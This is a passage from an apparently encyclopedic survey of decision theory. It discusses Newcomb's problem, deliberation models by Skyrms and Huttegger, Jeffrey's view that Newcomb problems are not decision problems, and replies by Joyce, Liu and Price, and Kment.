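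Eells replied that people who need to decide avoid staying undecided, and he built urgency into his own model. Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of evidential decision theory, so a model that relies on it amounts to a new theory. It is also unclear whether urgency would favour two-boxing, since someone in a hurry who is nearly sure she will take one box might well just take it.

In his 1990 paper, Skyrms considers an agent who knows in advance that she will maximise U and how she would break any tie. She can then be sure that she will do something ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, so one-boxing has probability zero from the start. Its V is therefore undefined, and V and U cannot conflict. But she is certain because she knows that she follows the causal rule, so this approach is of little use to someone trying to avoid that rule. The assumption is also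 stronger than it looks, because nobody can satisfy it in the Mean Demon case, where no act is ratifiable.

Skyrms thinks the hard case for agents with this kind of self-knowledge is instead the Nice Demon. A demon has predicted which of two acts the agent will do and has arranged a reward for her if the prediction is right, and she is certain that it is.

| | First act predicted | Second act predicted |
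|---|---|---|
| First act | 1 | 0 |
| Second act | 0 | 2 |

She gives probability 0.9 to doing the first act as predicted, 0.1 to doing the second as predicted, and zero to a wrong prediction. V is 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. U is 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

Deliberation cannot remove this disagreement between U and V. If her probability of a wrong prediction later rose above zero, a bettor could now get from her, for nothing, a bet that pays $1 if the prediction is wrong, and sell it back to her later at a profit. To avoid this sure loss, she must keep that probability at zero, so V stays at 1 and 2 while she is undecided. U ends at 1 and 0 if she settles on the first act and at 0 and 2 if she settles on the second, and neither pair matches V. Skyrms concludes that no coherent form of deliberation in which the conditional probabilities change continuously can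 bring V and U into agreement from every coherent starting point.

If she settles on the second act, V and U at least rank the same act highest. But an agent who followed U from the start would move towards the first act, which is also ratifiable, and stay there, getting half the reward. The theorem depends on her being certain that the demon is right, and Skyrms admits that a defender might refuse to count such starting beliefs as rational for these agents.

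### Letting the gap close by itself

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's assumption that the agent moves towards the act with the higher V, but replaces his assumption about the gap between P(M | one-boxing) and P(M | two-boxing). In Skyrms's model, the size of that gap depends on how sure the agent is of what she will do. Huttegger thinks this misrepresents Eells, who held that correlations disappear because the agent learns about her own attitudes, and she might learn a great deal about those while still undecided. In Huttegger's model, the two probabilities move towards each other throughout deliberation and stay equal once they meet.

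An agent who starts at 0.9 and 0.1 may lean towards one box at first. But the gap between the two probabilities keeps closing, and once it drops below 0.001, two-boxing has the higher V. She then moves towards two-boxing until she is certain to do it. She does not stop where the two acts have equal V, because her act still carries some evidence about the million, which gives her reason to go on thinking. In this model, deliberation about Newcomb's problem always ends in two-boxing.

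If the agent is sure that deliberation will break the correlation between her choice and the contents of the box, dominance favors taking both boxes. The question is whether she should expect the correlation to break. When the being fills the box only after she has chosen, the payoffs and initial probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but if she let deliberation break the correlation, she would take both boxes and usually lose the million. She therefore needs to know in which of the two cases deliberation will break it, and she could work this out from her causal beliefs. An evidential decision theorist who wants to avoid causal terms has to say that she simply has different expectations in the two cases about how her probabilities will change. Jeffrey later used this idea to explain causal judgment itself.

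Khan confirms Huttegger's result for Newcomb's problem but finds that it does not hold in Death in Damascus. In her version, Tereza can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and fleeing subtracts 1 from either. If a is the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and b is the same probability given that she flees, then V(staying) = 10a and V(fleeing) = 9 − 10b. Staying is therefore better when a + b is more than 0.9, and fleeing is better when it is less.

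Khan thinks it plausible that a and b approach each other at the same rate and meet at their average. Their sum and the difference between the two desirabilities then stay constant. If Tereza starts with a = 0.01 and b = 0.99, she ends up certain to stay. If she thinks Death is slightly worse at predicting flight, so that b is 0.85, she ends up certain to flee. A causal theorist like Joyce would instead have her flee with a probability a little below one half. Evidential deliberation could also reach that probability, but only if a and b changed in some other way and met at exactly the right moment.

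The details of the process do not matter in Newcomb's problem, because only the difference between the two conditional probabilities matters there, and any process that brings them together will reduce it. Death in Damascus is awkward for anyone who wants evidential and causal theory to agree in every case, but it is weaker evidence that the evidential answer is wrong, since causal theorists disagree about what Tereza should do.

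Huttegger does not claim that the two theories always agree. He accepts that deliberation does not always produce new information, and that an agent may reasonably believe the being knows more about how she decides than she can find out by introspection. The theories may then still disagree. David Lewis had made a related objection to Eells. He granted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge may never face a Newcomb problem, but held that a decision theory should also work for people who are only partly rational. Huttegger replies that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories, and that the causal theory is also demanding, since its users must weigh every relevant hypothesis about what depends on what.

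He says that an agent whose gap remains open lacks "integrity", because she thinks that something besides her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts is helping to determine her choice. He regards this as a special predicament, and agents with integrity as the natural subject of decision theory. Yet Nozick's story comes close to describing the predicament, because the being presumably also predicted the choices of people who had examined their own minds carefully. If a gap of more than 0.001 remains after the agent's introspection, one-boxing still has the higher V.

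## Jeffrey's final view that Newcomb problems are not decision problems

Jeffrey's last book, *Subjective Probability* (2004), ends by concluding that "Newcomb problems are not decision problems". In a note, he renounced his earlier view that they were. If he is right, Nozick's story has no correct choice, so it is not a counterexample to the rule of maximising V. Most of the argument is in his web draft, *Decision*. It starts from the idea that an agent's causal judgments are reflected in how she expects her probabilities to change.

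### Which probabilities stay fixed

If a cause makes its effect more probable, the effect also makes the cause more probable, so a correlation alone can't show which is which. Following the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, Jeffrey suggests that the difference shows when the probability of the cause changes. The believer in deterrence, for example, gives war a probability of 0.1 if her nation arms and 0.8 if it disarms. If her probability of arming rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as she deliberates, those two probabilities stay the same, but the probability that the nation armed, given that war occurs, rises from 0.11 to 0.53. Jeffrey calls the constancy of the 0.1 and 0.8 rigidity, and he takes it as the mark of treating arming as a cause.

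According to Jeffrey, to see oneself as facing a decision is to expect one's probabilities for the states to change only because one's probabilities for the acts change. The probabilities of the states given the acts are then rigid, V stays constant throughout deliberation, and V is all the agent needs. In a Newcomb problem, a hidden factor that Jeffrey calls a deep state influences both the act and the state, and the probabilities given the deep state are rigid instead.

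Ordinary decisions also involve deep states, such as the sort of person one is. These states affect the outcome only through what one does, so the act screens them off and one can ignore them.

This lets Jeffrey answer Skyrms's complaint that choosing suitable states takes causal judgment. He replies that the agent need not label anything as a cause. She could describe a gene in purely biochemical terms, and its causal role would show in which of her conditional probabilities stayed constant. Her causal beliefs may well be why she expects them to stay constant, but Jeffrey never objected to agents having such beliefs.

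Jeffrey's test is less reliable when an agent expects the being to remain accurate throughout her deliberation. The probability of the million then stays at 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing until she acts, so these probabilities are rigid relative to her acts. By Jeffrey's test, she is treating one-boxing as a cause of the million, although she knows that it is not. Jeffrey doubted that the probabilities would stay constant in the case of an infallible being, but constancy is more plausible when the being is good but fallible.

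### Fisher's smoker

Jeffrey's main example is the smoker who believes Fisher's hypothesis. In Jeffrey's version, the probability that she will go on smoking is 0.9 if she has the bad gene and 0.5 if she has the good one. Her probability of cancer is 0.2 with the bad gene and 0.01 with the good one, whether or not she smokes. She starts with a probability of 0.3 that she has the bad gene, so her probability of smoking is 0.62, and

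P(cancer | smoking) = (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) / 0.62 ≈ 0.093

P(cancer | quitting) = (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) / 0.38 = 0.025

Jeffrey's results follow if the smoker values smoking at 100 without cancer and 1 with it, and quitting at 95 without cancer and 0 with it.

| | V(smoking) | V(quitting) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene unknown | 90.8 | 92.6 | quitting ahead by 1.8 |
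| Bad gene | 80.2 | 76.0 | smoking ahead by 4.2 |
| Good gene | 99.01 | 94.05 | smoking ahead by 4.96 |

If she became certain which gene she had, her act would give her no further evidence about whether she would get cancer. Her probability of cancer given smoking would equal her probability given not smoking, at either 0.2 or 0.01, and in both cases smoking would have the higher V. She can work this out without learning which gene she has, or even assigning a definite probability to having either one.

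A causal decision theorist reasons in almost the same way. Averaging the last two differences with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 puts smoking ahead by 4.73, which is exactly its lead in causal expected utility. But Jeffrey calls this a quasi-decision problem rather than a decision problem, because information about the smoker's gene, not a decision, would change her probabilities.

### The odds on two-boxing

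Jeffrey also argues that a Newcomb problem gives the agent too much information. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is empty given two-boxing, p′ the probability that it is empty given one-boxing, and q the probability of two-boxing given that it is empty. The probability that she takes both boxes and the opaque one is empty can be written in two ways, and so can the probability that she takes one box and it is empty:

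p · P(two-boxing) = q · P(empty)

p′ · P(one-boxing) = (1 − q) · P(empty)

Dividing the first equation by the second gives

P(two-boxing) / P(one-boxing) = qp′ / ((1 − q)p)

If p is 0.9, p′ is 0.1 and q is 0.9, the odds that the agent will take both boxes are even. The description of the problem therefore already determines how likely she is to take both boxes, and if all three numbers are fixed, she cannot make up her mind without contradicting it.

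But she does not need q to calculate V. If she is told only p and p′, she can become 99 per cent sure that she will two-box, and q then rises to 0.999. Oddly, the formula also does not determine the odds when the being is infallible, because it gives zero divided by zero.

Having a value for q does not seem to remove the decision in other problems either. Suppose the believer in deterrence learns that, of the nations in her position that ended up at war, one in nine had armed. If she adopts this figure as her own probability, the formula makes her odds on arming even, yet she still has to decide whether to arm. Jeffrey would say that she should let the figure change as she deliberates and keep only the probabilities of war given each act. That is reasonable, but then the argument depends on his account of rigidity, because the figure rules out a decision only if there is some reason to hold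 it constant.

### Finding out what one will do

The smoker may be able to change her probability of smoking only within narrow limits. If she knew which gene she had, that probability would be 0.9 or 0.5, depending on the gene, with neither close to certainty. Jeffrey says that her gene has committed her to one of two gambles whose possible outcomes are smoking and quitting. She did not choose the gamble and cannot choose its outcome. She is trying to discover how her mind is already made up. He remarks that people who have repeatedly "quit" will recognise this condition, with its cycles of temptation, resolution and betrayal.

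Jeffrey applies the same diagnosis to the prisoner's dilemma. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter argued that two rational prisoners should both keep silent because they can expect to reach the same answer, like two bright children doing the same sum. Jeffrey objects that the probability a prisoner assigns to the other's answer, given her own, will change as she becomes surer of her own. A causal decision theorist would conclude that she should confess, but Jeffrey does not, and says her trouble is that she doesn't know what is moving her.

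The box problem is harder to treat this way. Jeffrey admits that anyone can surely take one box or both, so the agent cannot be committed to a gamble between them. He suggests that the story is closer to an extreme version of the smoker's, in which one gene makes smoking almost certain and the other makes quitting almost certain. But a much weaker influence is enough for a Newcomb problem. Suppose that half of all people are of a type that two-boxes 52 per cent of the time, that the rest two-box 48 per cent of the time, and that the being fills the box only for the second type. V is then 520,000 for one-boxing and 481,000 for two-boxing. It is hard to believe that such a slight inclination settles anyone's choice in advance.

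Jeffrey compares Newcomb problems to the staircase in M. C. Escher's lithograph *Ascending and Descending*, on which people climb continuously and arrive back where they started. Every step looks sound, but no such staircase could exist. In a Newcomb problem, it makes sense that the agent can take either act, that her act is evidence of a state she cannot influence, and that a deep state explains the connection. But if she accepts that the deep state fixes her chance of two-boxing at, say, 0.9, she can't also think she can make two-boxing certain by choosing it.

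Slezak (2006) thinks the comparison is apt. He counts Jeffrey among the supporters of a "no box" view, according to which the problem is ill-formed or incoherent and has no right choice. He wants to go further and state precisely which logical features produce the illusion, as with the paradoxes of self-reference.

Jeffrey's comparison with Escher's staircase would be more convincing if he had derived a contradiction from the Newcomb story. A chance of 0.9 may describe people of a certain type before they decide. Someone who has just decided to take two boxes knows more about herself, and can be nearly certain of what she will do without denying that the figure was right for people like her. A Newcomb problem with a mediocre predictor also looks possible to build, unlike Escher's staircase.

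Recent work still treats Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) specifies that the predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future, and that nobody can change the contents of the boxes after the predictor has set them up. It also requires that the agent have ample time to think after the setup, since earlier deliberation might influence the prediction. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) likewise addresses what the agent should do without first addressing whether she has a decision to make.

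### Preferring what one cannot choose

Jeffrey says that the smoker has no decision left to make, but also that she would be foolish to quit, or even to try. On his theory, she can prefer smoking to quitting even if neither is up to her, just as people can prefer sun to rain. But by his own measure she prefers quitting, because quitting has the higher V as long as she does not know her gene. Jeffrey also says that there is much to be said for ranking quitting higher as news, because it is not an option.

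The two rankings are consistent because smoking ranks higher given either gene, while quitting ranks higher only when the gene is unknown. But only the first ranking could make quitting foolish, and a causal decision theorist would use that ranking to advise someone who does not know her gene. Also, a person can be foolish only about something at least partly up to her.

Trying to quit seems to be up to the smoker. If so, she has a decision between trying and not trying, and if people with the good gene are more likely to try, that decision is a Newcomb problem. Jeffrey could reply that trying is not an option either. He could then still say that she has a preference but no choice, but he would have to withdraw his remark that trying would be foolish.

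### Whether an agent can predict her own choice

In a 2007 reply, James Joyce reads Jeffrey as arguing that people in Newcomb problems have so much evidence linking their acts to the states that they cannot see their choices as free, or as causes of what follows. Joyce thinks this overlooks how closely an agent's beliefs about her present options are tied to the causes of her acts. She creates new evidence about what she will do by making up her mind, and this evidence can outweigh any correlation she knew of beforehand. Joyce concludes that Newcomb problems are real decision problems and counterexamples to evidential decision theory.

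Liu and Price (2019) explain the model behind this reply in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. Joyce distinguishes an agent's decision from her act and treats her belief that she has decided on an act as part of the decision. The belief grows stronger as the act comes to look better than the alternatives, and deliberation ends when she is certain. Because the belief helps to make itself true, strengthening it in this way is not wishful thinking, and she may set aside earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. Joyce calls this principle evidential autonomy.

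The principle seems to refute the argument about odds in the case of the two boxes. Even odds on two-boxing are just earlier evidence, which the agent overrides by deciding. The principle is less effective in the smoker's case, because Joyce limits it to acts that the agent thinks depend exclusively on the outcome of her present decision. Someone who has often decided to quit and then lit another cigarette has good reason to think that quitting is not such an act. Jeffrey's account is therefore most plausible for her, and Joyce's for someone choosing between one-boxing and two-boxing.

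Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, doubts that the model explains why people seem free to choose. She argues that a self-fulfilling belief is justified, if at all, only after the agent has formed it, so that justification cannot license forming it. She thinks Joyce and others tacitly rely on an unexplained ability to believe at will. She instead explains the appearance of freedom partly by ignorance, since an agent can deliberate only about acts that her beliefs do not rule out. This offers Jeffrey little help, because an agent who gives two-boxing even odds has ruled out neither act, and neither has a smoker who gives smoking a probability of 0.62.

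Some philosophers deny that an agent can have any probability for an act while she is deciding whether to do it. Isaac Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Liu and Price show that this holds if, like Frank Ramsey, one measures degrees of belief by bets. If someone is offered $50 for taking one box, one-boxing becomes worth $50 more to her, so whether she accepts reveals nothing about how likely she thought one-boxing was. But the result depends on defining degrees of belief by bets. One could equally well let a phone track her habits and count its estimates as her degrees of belief.

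Liu and Price therefore regard Joyce's dispute with Levi as largely verbal. Joyce counts intentions as a special kind of belief, whereas Ramsey and Levi do not. Both sides can accept evidential autonomy, which Liu and Price trace to a general feature of self-knowledge. When someone is asked whether she believes it is raining, she considers the weather and not her own mind. Similarly, someone deciding what to do considers the reasons for each act, and learns what she will do by deciding. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, also distinguishes predicting from deciding by the reasons a person uses. Someone who predicts that she will lose relies on ordinary evidence that losing is likely.

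If this is right, Jeffrey's agent has no use for odds worked out from the being's record while she is choosing. But even if she sets aside evidence about which act she will perform, the million is still more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing, because those probabilities concern what each act would indicate if she performed it. Price stated a stronger principle in 1993, that agents treat free actions as probabilistically independent of everything except their effects. Taken literally, this means that taking one box is no evidence of the million, so V favours two boxes and Newcomb's problem is no counterexample to evidential theory. Joyce quotes Price and calls the remark basically right, but his own conclusion about Newcomb problems needs the weaker principle.

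### Acts settled in advance

An agent may still have a decision to make even if something beyond her influence has already settled what she will do. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment discusses a bet devised by Arif Ahmed in which an agent who is certain that determinism is true can raise her arm or keep it down. The payoffs depend on whether yesterday's state of the world and the laws of nature together require her to keep it down.

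| | Past requires arm down | Past does not require it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

Raising her arm is $9 better in each column, and she cannot influence the past, so according to standard causal theory she should raise it. But if she raises it, the past did not require her to keep it down, and she loses $1, whereas she wins $1 if she keeps it down. Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep it down. The bet therefore has a sensible answer even though she is certain that the past has settled what she will do. This counts against Jeffrey's inference that if an act is already settled, there is no decision to make.

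Kment concludes that an agent should assess her options by evidential theory on the assumption that facts she cannot influence determine her act, and by causal theory on the assumption that they do not. She should then average the two assessments, weighting each according to how strongly she believes its assumption. He takes no position on whether she is free if her act is determined.

Suppose the weights are her probabilities for the two assumptions, and the other figures are the same under both. If the being is right nine times in ten, one-boxing is better when her probability that her act is determined exceeds 1 in 800. Fisher's smoker should quit only if her probability that her act is determined exceeds about 0.72.
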